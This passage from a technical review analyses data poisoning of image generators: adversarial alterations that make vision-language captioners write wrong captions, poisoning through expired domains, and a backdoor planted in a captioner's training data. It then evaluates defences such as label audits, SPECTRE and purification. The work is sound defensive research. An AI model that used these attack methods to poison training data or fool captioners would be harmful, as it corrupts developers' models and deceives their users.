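An attacker has to alter the image itself to corrupt the label that a captioner writes for it. In 2025, researchers at the University of Chicago's SAND Lab, who also made Nightshade, described such an attack, called adversarial mislabelling poison (AMP). For example, they alter a photograph of a statue so slightly that people still see a statue, but the captioner describes a cat. The developer's own software then pairs the photograph with that caption.

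AMP isn't quite label flipping, because it changes the image. But the change mainly affects the captioner, and the image generator receives what looks to a person like an ordinary image with the wrong caption.

### How developers caption training pictures

To see how common automatic captioning is, the Chicago researchers first read the publications and documentation for 13 text-to-image models released between October 2022 and October 2024. They found no information about captions for three (SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX). Of the other ten, two early versions of Stable Diffusion used captions from the web, and all eight models from DALL-E 3 onward used captions written by a vision-language model. Six of those eight used a captioner whose weights anyone can download.

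Developers have continued to caption training pictures with models since the survey. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using a model such as Qwen2.5-VL, while *Lens* (2026) and *SeFi-Image* (2026) print the instructions given to their captioners. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, describes X-Omni, a project that replaced the captions of 200 million web pictures, some from LAION.

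A captioner that corrects every flipped web caption reduces β to zero, but some developers keep the web captions too. *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested a training set that uses the original caption half the time and a generated one the other half. Suppose such a set contains 100 correctly captioned cats and 100 dogs whose web captions mention a cat. The cats appear with the word "cat" every time and the dogs half the time, so β is one third, compared with one half with the web captions alone.

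Captioners also make mistakes without an attacker. *VIVECaption* (Ananth, Liu and Cai, 2026) lists invented objects and poor fine-grained understanding among captioners' faults. Developers test for such mistakes when they choose a captioner. *GPIC* (2026), which describes a collection of 100 million pictures, compared candidates on summary quality, counting, spatial relations, attributes, reading text and speed, and chose the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. None of those criteria measures resistance to altered pictures.

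### Misleading the captioner

The Chicago researchers tested AMP on three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They took pictures from LAION-Aesthetics and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection with many detailed photographs, and chose 25 pairs of source and target concepts in each. They changed each pixel value by at most about 6% of its range. They counted an attempt as successful if the caption named the target concept, left out the source concept, and, according to CLIP, fitted a picture of the target better than a picture of the source.

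| Captioner | LAION-Aesthetics, % miscaptioned | Photo-Concept-Bucket, % miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 73 | 89 |
| BLIP-3 | 71 | 93 |
| CogVLM | 72 | 91 |

The average success rate is 72% on the first dataset and 91% on the second. The researchers suggest that alterations are easier to hide in detailed photographs than in pictures of a single object on a plain background. The test is fairly strict, since a caption that says "kitten" when the target is "cat" counts as a failure.

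Changing the captioner's instructions made little difference. The researchers tried five versions on CogVLM, including one that asked for the most detailed caption possible and one that asked for only what was visible, without speculation. With every version, the captions matched the target picture at least 94% as well as that picture's own caption did. *SeFi-Image* similarly instructs its captioner to put accuracy before richness and to leave out anything uncertain. That may reduce guessing, but it wouldn't filter out wrong content that an attack has led the captioner to describe with confidence.

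### Training generators on the wrong captions

In the second stage, the researchers fine-tuned three existing image generators on 12,500 image-caption pairs, which included 125 altered pictures for each of 25 target concepts. They then prompted the generators for each target concept and used CLIP to classify each resulting picture as one of 100 concepts. They measured attack success as the share of pictures that CLIP did not classify as the requested concept. For comparison, they trained the same generators on unaltered pictures with wrong captions.

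| Generator | Attack success, AMP | Attack success, ordinary wrong captions |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| SDXL | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| FLUX | 0.99 | 1.00 |

These results are for the CogVLM captioner and the Photo-Concept-Bucket dataset. Each figure is based on about 250 generated pictures, so the gaps for SDXL and FLUX are too small to distinguish from chance. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, AMP beat ordinary wrong captions with all three captioners on both datasets, by 1 to 10 percentage points. The researchers think the altered pictures are harder for the generator to fit and so change its weights more, and they found that its error was higher on the altered pairs. But the two sets of captions may also differ in wording. Training on AMP's captions with the unaltered pictures would show whether the alterations or the wording made the difference.

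The CLIP-based score doesn't show what a failed picture contains, so a generator that draws statues for "cat" and one that draws meaningless shapes would both score 1.00. The researchers say the pictures often matched the source concept, but the score doesn't measure how often. Even a clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scores 0.09.

The 3,125 altered pictures make up a quarter of the fine-tuning data, which makes general damage to the generator a serious possibility. Ding and colleagues' model lost about half its accuracy on unpoisoned concepts when 20% of its pairs were wrong. Those pairs covered ten times as many concepts, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but some of AMP's success could come from general damage.

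### How many altered pictures it takes

The researchers also varied the number of altered pictures per concept on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The mixture from earlier sections can explain most of the results without any general damage. Suppose that fine-tuning replaces what the generator knew about a word, that each concept has $n$ correct pictures in the new data, and that $m$ altered ones compete with them. If the generator fails on every altered share of requests and on 9% of the rest, then

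$$\text{attack success}=\beta+0.09\,(1-\beta),\qquad \beta=\frac{m}{m+n}$$

The table uses $n=13$, which gives a good fit to the measurements but is not a count that the researchers report.

| Altered pictures per concept | Predicted with 13 correct pictures | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 25 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 125 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

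Thirteen pictures would be about one in 700 of the clean pairs, which is plausible for a common concept. (The researchers' text puts success with 25 pictures above 0.6, but their table gives 0.58.)

The assumption that fine-tuning replaces earlier knowledge is also plausible. The researchers trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 5,000 steps of 256 pictures each, so it went through the 12,500 pairs about 100 times. SDXL went through them about 50 times and FLUX about 25 times. The attack's success with 25 pictures therefore depends on long fine-tuning as well as a small dataset.

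They also trained one model from scratch, using the Stable Diffusion 1.5 design and about 500,000 pairs from LAION-Aesthetics with captions by LLaVA. With 500 altered pictures for each of 25 concepts, or 2.5% of the data, attack success was 0.97. This test is the closest to a model's original training, but there was no clean model to compare it with, because the researchers had the resources for only one such run. The model went through its data only about five times, and a clean model with so little training might also fail on many requests. If each concept were as common as in the calculation above, it would have nearly 700 correct pictures and β would be about 42%, so the mixture of correct and altered pictures wouldn't explain 0.97 by itself.

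### When the attacker doesn't know the captioner

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has the captioner's weights. Alterations designed for one captioner misled others less than 1% of the time, so an attacker who guessed the wrong captioner would almost always fail. A second version of AMP, designed to work across captioners, misled LLaVA in 73% of cases, BLIP-3 in 81% and CogVLM in only 19%. The researchers suspect that the attack worked less well on CogVLM because its vision encoder, which turns a picture into numbers, differs more from the ones they used to design the alterations.

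They also tested this version on two commercial services and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the wrong captions that came back.

| Captioning service | Miscaptioned | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure AI | 42% | 0.82 |
| Google Vertex AI | 45% | 0.73 |

These tests used only the four concept pairs on which the basic attack had worked best, so the attack would probably succeed less often on typical pairs. But with four poisoned concepts instead of 25, the altered pictures would make up only 4% of a fine-tuning set of the same size, so the high success rates are harder to attribute to general damage to the model.

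The main fine-tuning runs and the tests on commercial services used only altered pictures that had received a wrong caption. To get 125 wrong captions, an attacker would need about 174 pictures at a 72% success rate, or about 300 at 42%. That isn't a large difference, and anyone with access to the captioner can check the captions in advance. Assuming that every altered picture has a wrong caption is much less realistic if the developer's captioner is secret, because the attacker may then get no wrong captions at all.

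### Getting altered pictures into a dataset

Automatic captioning makes it easier to poison a dataset by buying expired domains on its list of addresses. The attacker can't choose the original captions, so the experiments in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* began with a search for suitable ones on domains that were for sale. If a developer later replaces all the captions, as X-Omni did for pictures from LAION, the attacker can use every picture they control to target the same word.

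This could make the attack far more concentrated. In the earlier example, \$60 bought 40,000 pictures, but only 16 of them had a caption with the chosen word. If a captioner miscaptioned 72% of the 40,000, the attacker would get 28,800 wrong pictures for that word. A word in 0.04% of LAION-400M's captions has about 160,000 correct pictures, so β would be about 15%. This rough estimate uses 2023 prices, assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the captioner, and ignores that longer captions mention more things. Still, a share this large would matter even in a model's original training, where a few hundred pictures would not.

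Artists could also use AMP on their own pictures for the same purpose as Nightshade, and the researchers planned a tool for this called Hemlock. The lab's Glaze website, *Protecting Artists from Generative AI*, lists Glaze and Nightshade but not Hemlock.

### Newer vision-language models

Researchers tested similar alterations on much newer models in 2026. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 image pairs per model. The strongest earlier attack averaged 45.2% on the same models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports a higher success rate on Claude 4.7 (76.5%) than on the older Claude 4.6 (69.2%).

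The relevance of these rates to captioning depends on how closely the description has to match the target picture. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), 3% to 15% of attempts on models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini families passed a strict similarity threshold of 0.9. A description can match less closely and still poison a word if it mentions the target and leaves out the source, but a similarity score doesn't show whether it does both.

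In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. These are selected examples, so they show how wrong a caption can be but not how often such errors occur.

Developers who caption hundreds of millions of pictures may well prefer a cheaper open model, as *GPIC* did. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an attacker needs only the vision encoder to design an alteration to a picture, and that many systems share the same open encoders. An attack could therefore work on a captioner even if its other parts are secret.

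*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) reports an alteration that works on any picture and makes captioning models output a chosen caption in 94–96% of cases. The alteration changes only 7 of the 577 patches into which the models divide a picture, but the change can still be conspicuous, and a developer might easily find a pattern repeated across thousands of pictures.

An attacker could also corrupt the captioner itself. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026) describes a backdoor planted through the captioner's training data. The captioner describes ordinary pictures correctly, but a trigger can make it output any caption the attacker wants, including one chosen long after the poisoning. Using this backdoor to mislabel an image generator's training data would require access to the data for both models, first the captioner's and then the generator's.

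These 2026 studies cover wrong descriptions but don't test how training on them affects an image generator. Given their results, the first stage of AMP probably still works on current models. The main evidence for the second stage is still the 2025 experiments.

### Defences and their cost

The Chicago researchers tried two kinds of inexpensive defence, again on their four strongest concept pairs. One compresses, blurs or adds noise to each picture before captioning it, then trains the generator on the original picture with the resulting caption. They tested each method against the basic attack and an adaptive one, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the alteration to survive it.

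| Treatment before captioning | Basic attack: miscaptioned | Basic: attack success | Adaptive attack: miscaptioned | Adaptive: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 0.04 | 89% | 0.94 |
| Blur | 11% | 0.09 | 42% | 0.76 |
| Random noise | 26% | 0.58 | 63% | 0.86 |

JPEG compression stops the basic attack completely but barely affects the adaptive one. A partial defence also reduces wrong captions more than it reduces failed pictures. Blur prevented more than half of the adaptive attack's wrong captions, but 76% of the generated pictures still failed because the attack needs few wrong pairs when the fine-tuning set is small.

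The other inexpensive defence is to remove suspicious pairs before training. The researchers set each filter to discard 5% of clean pairs, so a filter that picked pairs at random would catch 5% of the poisoned ones. Filtering by picture quality caught 6% and filtering by caption quality caught 1%, so neither helped. Filtering out pairs on which an existing generator had a high error caught 45%. Filtering out pairs that CLIP scored as poorly matched caught all of the poisoned pairs, but only 6% once the researchers designed the alterations to mislead CLIP as well.

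The adaptive attacker in these tests knows exactly how the defence works, including which model scores the pairs. Keeping those details secret might not help a developer much. The version of AMP designed for unknown captioners wasn't tuned to any of these defences, yet the CLIP filter caught only 13% of its pictures. The attack also misled the captioner in 77% of cases after JPEG compression.

Stronger cleaning stops more of the attack but makes the captions worse. Diffusion purification adds noise to a picture and then uses a diffusion model to restore it, which removes most fine alterations. It reduced the adaptive attack's miscaptioning rate to 1.7%. But it also blurred or distorted clean pictures, and the average CLIP match between pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24. More than a quarter of the dataset fell below 0.2, a common cut-off for discarding pairs. A generator trained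 on these captions did poorly even without an attack. It drew no birds when given a prompt about two small birds by the sea.

Purification is also slow. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took over 26 days on one older graphics processor. At that speed, cleaning the 100 million pictures in *GPIC* would take one processor more than 140 years. Faster hardware would shorten this considerably. The purifier in this test was trained on ImageNet, and one trained on a wider range of pictures might damage the captions less.

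Another option is to use several captioners, as Nvidia did for its SANA model. The researchers copied SANA's method, which generates a caption with each of three captioners and uses CLIP scores to choose among them. When the method always took the best-scoring caption, the adaptive attack produced a wrong caption 99% of the time, because the altered picture misled CLIP too. When the choice was more random, the rate fell to 38%, close to the one-third expected if one of the three captioners were misled, but attack success was still 0.60.

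Discarding every picture on which the captioners disagree might work better than choosing one caption. But the version of AMP for unknown captioners often misled both LLaVA and BLIP-3, so agreement between two captioners doesn't guarantee a correct caption. This rule would also discard clean pictures that are hard to describe.

The researchers expect each defence to lead to a new attack. Their results support this for defences that leave the captioner unchanged, but some newer work tries to make the captioner more reliable. *PDA* (2026) prompts a vision-language model with further questions about a picture and corrects the caption where the answers conflict with it. This can fix individual errors but may do less against AMP, since a model that mistakes a statue for a cat could give answers consistent with that mistake.

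Changing the vision encoder addresses the weakness more directly. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) found that attacks aiming for a specific caption almost always succeeded on LLaVA with its original encoder. Existing encoders trained to resist alterations, such as FARE, partly protected against small changes, but most attacks succeeded when each pixel value could change by up to 3% of its range. The study's own two methods suppressed the attacks and still produced good captions, which purification failed to do. These methods would still need testing against larger alterations, because AMP allows changes twice as large, and against an attacker who designs alterations specifically for them.

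## Finding flipped labels before training

Developers can check labels before training even when the labels come from annotators, data vendors or someone else's labelling model, where a more reliable captioner doesn't help. In a label audit, they give every image-label pair a suspicion score, delete the most suspicious pairs and train on the rest.

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) defines detection as a score plus a threshold. Dey and Islam treat the choice of features as a third part of the audit. Features are the numbers a network computes from an image, and two images count as similar if their features are close. The features can come from a network trained on the suspect labels or from an encoder trained elsewhere without those labels.

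### Three ways to score a label

The simplest score is nearest-neighbour disagreement. Take an image labelled "cat" and find the 20 images in the dataset most similar to it. If 17 of them carry another label, the score is 17/20, or 0.85. For $k$ neighbours $N(i)$ of image $i$, with given labels $\tilde y$, the score is

$$d(i)=\frac{1}{k}\,\big|\{\,j\in N(i):\tilde y_j\neq\tilde y_i\,\}\big|$$

A cut at 0.5 deletes every image whose label most of its neighbours contradict.

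This test goes wrong when most labels in a group of similar images are flipped. In the earlier example, an attacker relabelled 60 of 100 similar poodles "cat". If a poodle's nearest neighbours are all poodles, a relabelled one scores about 0.4 and a correctly labelled one about 0.6, so the audit would keep the flips and delete the correct labels.

Comparing an image with class averages avoids this particular trap. Let $f_i$ be the features of image $i$ and $\mu_c$ the average features of all images labelled $c$, both scaled to length 1, and let $s_i(c)=f_i^{\top}\mu_c$ be the similarity between them. The score is how much better the best-fitting class matches the image than its own label does:

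$$\max_c s_i(c)\;-\;s_i(\tilde y_i)$$

An image labelled "cat" with a similarity of 0.7 to the dog average and 0.5 to the cat average scores 0.2, the difference. An image closest to its own class's average scores 0. Sixty poodles among 5,000 cats barely move the cat average, so they should still stand out. Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack does move it, because it adds 1,499 flipped images to about 5,000 cats. They therefore also tried a trimmed version, which drops the fifth of each class furthest from its average and then recomputes the average.

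The third score uses a classifier's predictions. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, start with cross-validation, so that each prediction comes from a model that didn't train on the image in question. A model that had memorised the image might simply return the given label. Each class $j$ then gets its own threshold, the average probability of $j$ over the set $X_j$ of images labelled $j$:

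$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j\mid x)$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.6 for "dog" and 0.7 for "cat". An image labelled "cat" with a probability of 0.65 for "dog" and 0.3 for "cat" passes only the dog threshold, so the method counts it as a probable dog. If several classes pass, the method uses the most probable one. It counts every image this way in a table of given labels against probable classes, then uses the table to estimate the number of errors for each pair. On ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled "projectile".

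Confident Learning assumes that whether a label is flipped depends only on the image's class. An attacker who picks individual images violates this assumption. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10, the labels that the method flags don't match well with the errors that people recognise.

### SPECTRE

Defences against backdoors usually look for unusual groups of images instead of contradictory labels. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) trains a network on the suspect data, takes its features for all images with one label, and finds the direction in which they vary most. It then flags images that lie far out along that direction. If the correct images vary more in a direction other than the one that separates them from the backdoored images, the method picks the wrong direction and can miss the backdoored images.

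*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) corrects for this natural variation. It estimates the average and spread of the correct images' features with statistical methods that a minority of outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the features so that correct images vary equally in every direction. This makes a small poisoned group stand out if it differs from the rest in a direction where correct images originally varied little. *SPECTRE* deletes the most unusual images, 1.5 times as many as were poisoned, and trains a new network on the rest. A real defender would have to guess how many were poisoned.

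Jha and colleagues tested detection methods against FLIP, their backdoor attack that works only by flipping chosen labels. With 1,500 flips and a wave-pattern trigger, SPECTRE reduced attack success to 1.7%. A method based on the direction of greatest variance left it at 79.4%, and one based on clustering left it at 86.3%. They recommend using SPECTRE even when all the images in a dataset are clean.

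### The same scores on different features

Dey and Islam asked whether such defences perform poorly because of the score or because of the features, which come from a network that has already fitted the flipped labels. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 FLIP labels, 3% of the training set, changing only the features and keeping the attack and scores fixed. The frozen encoder was DINOv2, a public network that others had trained on web images without labels.

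They measured detection by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped image scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the dog-to-cat flips, nearest-neighbour disagreement had an AUROC of

- 0.546 on features from the poisoned model,
- 0.967 on features from the frozen encoder,
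- 0.995 on features from the same kind of network trained on clean labels.

The clean-label network shows that features from a trained classifier can help find flipped labels. Features from the classifier trained on the flipped labels fail because that classifier was fitting the flips. The clean-label network isn't a usable defence, since a developer with clean labels needs no audit. It was also almost certain to do well, because it had already fitted the correct label of every image under test.

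Even with an AUROC of 0.967, an average of 3.3% of the correctly labeled images rank above a given flip. With 48,500 correctly labeled images, that is about 1,600, more than the total number of flips. Dey and Islam therefore also report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flips in the ranked list down to a given flip, averaged over all flips. A random ranking scores 0.03.

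| Flips and score | AUPRC, poisoned model | AUPRC, frozen encoder | AUPRC, clean-label model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, neighbours | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Truck to deer, trimmed class averages | 0.27 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Dog to cat, neighbours | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| Dog to cat, trimmed class averages | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.00 |

Dey and Islam conclude that detection depends on the features rather than the score. The table supports this for the poisoned model, where no score works. On the frozen encoder, though, replacing neighbours with trimmed class averages adds 0.36 and 0.38, at least as much as the neighbour test gained from the better features. I think detection needs both features that the flips haven't influenced and a score that uses them well.

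*Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) also suggests that the choice of score matters when the features stay fixed. One of its methods ranks images by a classifier's penalty on the given label, and another checks whether the classifier's prediction agrees with that label. When the flips were asymmetric instead of symmetric, precision fell by 13 points for the ranking but only 3 for the agreement check.

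Dey and Islam tried finding flips by the poisoned model's penalty on the given label, which needs no extra encoder. To catch 90% of the flips, this audit would delete 14,382 correct images on truck-to-deer and 29,393 on dog-to-cat, compared with 69 and 2,082 for trimmed class averages on the frozen encoder. By the end of training, the model has memorised most of the flips, so their penalties are no longer high. A measure that follows the whole training run might do better. *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing* (2026) describes one called area under the margin, which tracks how far the given label's score is above the highest score among the other labels during training.

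Features from a trained network do work for finding wrong labels in other settings. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (Dang, Nguyen and Inoue, 2025) compares images by their features in a network's last hidden layer and reports high detection rates on several realistic kinds of label noise. Perhaps ordinary errors distort the features less than flips chosen to work together, but that is a guess.

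The case for a frozen encoder also applies only to scores that use the labels. Activation clustering splits the images under each label into two groups and flags one as suspect, without checking whether the label fits the images. Within the target class of the dog-to-cat attack, its AUROC was 0.903 on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on those of the frozen encoder, DINOv2. The poisoned model had learned to treat the flipped images as a group, while DINOv2 had not been trained on the flipped labels.

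### What the deletions cost

Using scores as a defence requires a rule for which examples to delete, and that rule can greatly affect how many flips are caught. Dey and Islam first used SPECTRE to delete the 2,728 highest-scoring examples in the whole dog-to-cat dataset, which caught 23% of the flips. Deleting the same number from only the examples labelled "cat" would have caught 81%. SPECTRE fits each class separately, so its scores aren't comparable between classes.

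They therefore had SPECTRE delete 20% of every class. For the frozen-encoder audit, they counted the images with a neighbour score above 0.5, then deleted the same number of images, taking those with the highest trimmed class-average scores. The two scores have different scales. A cutoff of 0.5 on the untrimmed class-average score would have flagged only 61 images on truck-to-deer and 3 on dog-to-cat. They trained a new ResNet-32 on the remaining images and averaged the results of three runs.

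| Flips and defence | Images deleted | Accuracy, % | Attack success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, none | 0 | 89.5 | 99.7 |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9 | 1.0 |
| Truck to deer, frozen-encoder audit | 2,981 | 92.2 | 0.2 |
| Dog to cat, none | 0 | 89.3 | 94.7 |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1 | 51.3 |
| Dog to cat, frozen-encoder audit | 2,728 | 91.9 | 24.3 |

Both defences stop the truck-to-deer attack, but SPECTRE deletes 20% of the data, while the frozen-encoder audit deletes 6%. The audit also brings accuracy close to the 92.6% of a model trained on clean labels. SPECTRE only halves the dog-to-cat attack's effect.

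The comparison is somewhat unfair to SPECTRE. The procedure published by Hayase and colleagues first identifies the target class, then deletes images only from that class. For the 1,209 flips labelled "deer", it would delete about 1,800 images if it found the class and knew the number of flips. Dey and Islam instead deleted images from every class, reasoning that the defender doesn't know which one is poisoned. They acknowledge that SPECTRE is far more efficient when the target class is known. It then catches 83% of the dog-to-cat flips along with 1,739 correctly labelled images, which is roughly competitive with their audit's 90% and 2,082. The comparison doesn't show how often SPECTRE's own step would identify the right class under FLIP.

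Extracting features with the frozen encoder took 8% as long as one training run, and the developer can reuse them whenever the labels change. SPECTRE needs a full training run before it can score anything.

### Better detection and safer models

Dey and Islam also gave several scores the same frozen features and the same number of deletions, then compared the retrained models.

| Score | Truck to deer: AUPRC | Truck to deer: attack success, % | Dog to cat: AUROC | Dog to cat: AUPRC | Dog to cat: attack success, % |
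|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 0.614 | 8.6 | 0.967 | 0.348 | 53.6 |
| Trimmed class averages | 0.976 | 0.2 | 0.951 | 0.727 | 25.7 |
| Confident Learning | 0.584 | 51.3 | 0.959 | 0.353 | 67.3 |

On dog-to-cat, the score with the lowest AUROC gives the safest model by a wide margin. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the top few per cent. AUPRC gives more weight to the top, and the score with the highest AUPRC gives the safest model on both pairs, but AUPRC isn't a reliable guide to safety either. On truck-to-deer, Confident Learning's AUPRC is only 0.03 below that of the neighbour test, yet attack success is six times as high after filtering with Confident Learning.

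This is probably because FLIP's success rises steeply with the number of flips. Jha and colleagues measured an attack success of 12% with 150 flips, 55% with 300 and 87% with 500. The neighbour audit caught 91.3% of the truck-to-deer flips, leaving about 130, and the attack success of 8.6% after that audit fits this pattern. The 51.3% after Confident Learning would fit if about 300 flips survived, meaning that it caught 80%. The calculation is rough, since flips that survive an audit may be weaker or stronger than those the attacker would have chosen for a small attack. Still, catching ten percentage points more of the flips could be enough to produce a nearly harmless model instead of one with a working backdoor.

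Dey and Islam give other examples of better detection with a worse model, but these are weaker evidence. Trimming the class averages raised AUPRC on dog-to-cat from 0.673 to 0.727, while attack success rose from 23.0% to 25.7%. That increase in attack success is about the size of the variation between training runs.

### Class pairs with room for hidden flips

The frozen-encoder audit removed the backdoor on one class pair out of four. On the other three, the classifier still assigned about a quarter of the triggered images to the target class (24.6% for car-to-truck, 24.4% for cat-to-dog and 24.3% for dog-to-cat). A small share of these errors is ordinary confusion between similar classes.

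To see where the audit would struggle, Dey and Islam counted the source-class images that could take the target label without a neighbour score above 0.5. The encoder already places these images among the target class, as it does with dogs that resemble cats. The count is 265 for dog-to-cat, 82 for cat-to-dog, 72 for car-to-truck and zero for truck-to-deer. Only truck-to-deer had full protection, so the link between a zero count and full protection is based on a single pair. The counts don't rank the other three pairs by how well the audit protected them. Of the 90 ordered pairs in CIFAR-10, 29 have a count of zero. Counting needs clean labels, so a defender can't use it to screen a suspect dataset.

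An attacker who knows the audit can target such images. Dey and Islam let the attacker compute the defender's scores and choose only flips whose scores stay below a limit. On dog-to-cat, the class-average audit then caught 1.4% of the flips meant to evade it, while the neighbour audit caught 58.5% of the same flips. The neighbour audit is also harder to evade. Under one limit, equally strict for both audits, the attacker found 5 flips that could pass the neighbour audit and 579 that could pass the class-average audit.

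Switching audits didn't produce a safer model, though. When each audit deleted 5% of the data, attack success was 24.2% with the audit that the attacker had targeted and 22.2% with the other, a difference within the noise. Dey and Islam take this as a sign that removal saturates, meaning that catching more flips eventually stops helping, but the attack was too weak to test this well. Deletion lowered attack success by only 4 to 5 points in these experiments, so the evasive flips can't have reached much more than 29% even with no audit, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack. The results do show that this attacker, who chose which images to flip but didn't redesign the new labels, lost most of the backdoor's effectiveness by evading the audit. A stronger attacker might lose less.

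The study covers one dataset, one victim architecture, one working trigger, one number of flips and four class pairs, two of which are the same pair in opposite directions. DINOv2 is unusually well suited to CIFAR-10. A nearest-neighbour vote on its features alone classifies the images with 96.3% accuracy, so wrong labels can be found with almost no help from the dataset's own labels. Medical scans or satellite pictures might not group as neatly, and Dey and Islam name this as the limitation they would raise first.

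### Auditing a generator's training data

Nothing in a label audit depends on what the developer trains afterwards, so the same procedure can clean the data for a class-conditional generator. The benefit should be easier to predict than for a classifier. If $m$ flipped images and $n$ correct ones share a label, and the audit catches a share $R$ of the flips and wrongly deletes a share $d$ of the correct images, the mixture weight becomes

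$$\beta'=\frac{(1-R)\,m}{(1-R)\,m+(1-d)\,n}$$

With 1,499 flipped images, most of them dogs, mixed in with 5,000 real cats, β starts at 23%. Catching 67.7% of the flips, as the neighbour audit did at its 0.5 cut, would lower β to about 9%, and catching 90% would lower it to about 3% (ignoring any real cats that are also deleted). A generator's wrong pictures should decline roughly in proportion to the flips, whereas a backdoor can survive a partial cleaning almost intact.

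Deleting correctly labelled images by mistake may harm a generator more than a classifier. The neighbour audit flagged about 1,600 correctly labelled images in the truck-to-deer data, and it would probably flag many of the same ones in a dataset nobody had attacked, because they look unlike the rest of their class. Removing them can have little effect on a classifier's average accuracy, but a generator that never trains on unusual cats won't draw them. Measuring only how often the generator draws the wrong class wouldn't reveal this loss.

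No published study appears to have audited a dataset for deliberately flipped labels, deleted the suspect examples and retrained an image generator. The nearest result concerns ordinary label noise. Na and colleagues report that their noise-tolerant training method still improves a diffusion model after a conventional label correction. Correction therefore seems not to fix the problem completely, but this is little evidence of how well an audit would work against an attacker. Other work on generators handles noisy labels during training instead of cleaning them first, as in *Soft Curriculum for Learning Conditional GANs with Noisy-Labeled and Uncurated Unlabeled Data* (2023).

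### Filtering captions by similarity

Text-to-image developers already check captions by computing the CLIP similarity between each picture and its text, then deleting pairs that score below a cut-off. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes such filtering as typical for web data and notes that LAION-400M consists of 400 million pairs that passed a CLIP filter. *BlendFusion* (2026) optionally applies the same kind of cut-off to captions written by a vision-language model.

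A filter like this should remove a photograph of a dog with the caption "cat". It is much less suited to catching the caption "A cat asleep on a red sofa" on a picture of a dog asleep on a red sofa, because most of the caption is right and the similarity may stay above the cut-off. A possible remedy, suggested by the class-average score, is to compare the caption with copies that name other animals and check whether one fits the picture better. That would take many more comparisons, and someone would have to choose the alternatives.

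Filtering a dataset when it is published doesn't protect against someone who buys expired domains and later puts different pictures at the listed addresses, so the developer has to score the pairs again after downloading them. Even then, an attacker who can alter pictures may fool the filter, as the adaptive attack on captioners did.

A vision-language model can also rate how well a caption matches its image. *Trust the Model* (2025) uses a small one to score image-caption pairs from 1 to 10. On 4,994 pairs from a web dataset, pairs with higher scores tended to have higher CLIP similarity. This shows that the two automatic methods tend to agree, but it doesn't measure how many deliberately wrong captions either would catch.

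### Checking the output class by class

Any audit will miss some flips, so the developer should also check what the trained generator draws. They can request many pictures of each class, have a trusted classifier label them, and tabulate the requested classes against those labels. Pooled FID misses this damage because the flips only move pictures between classes. A table with one row per class shows failures that an average can hide. In Ding and colleagues' ImageNet experiment with ten poisoned classes, accuracy on those classes was 1.3%, but the average over all 1,000 classes fell only from 73.5% to 71.7%.

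The number of pictures needed depends on β. The chance that $n$ pictures include at least one of the wrong class is

$$1-(1-\beta)^n$$

so about 300 pictures per class give a 95% chance of seeing a mismatch when β is 1%. In practice the classifier makes mistakes as well. If it calls 6% of real cats dogs, a β of 3% raises the count of apparent dogs only to between 8% and 9%. With 1,000 pictures the increase is about three and a half standard errors, which is detectable, but only if the developer knows the 6%. The pattern helps too. Dogs among the cats, without a similar number of cats among the dogs, suggest a one-way flip.

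A developer with no clean labels might still manage this check by training a classifier on the suspect dataset and using it to detect pictures of the wrong class from a generator trained on the same data. If its training stops early, a classifier tolerates scattered one-way flips in up to nearly half of a class, while a generator reproduces flips that affect only a few per cent. The method would not work for flips concentrated on one kind of image, because both models would learn the same mistake.

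Nobody can check every possible word in a text-to-image model, but a developer updating an existing model can give the old and new versions the same prompts and look for words that now produce images of a different class. Because an attack on one word also affects words with related meanings, a prompt for "puppy" may reveal an attack on "dog".

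## Training methods that limit the effect of flipped labels

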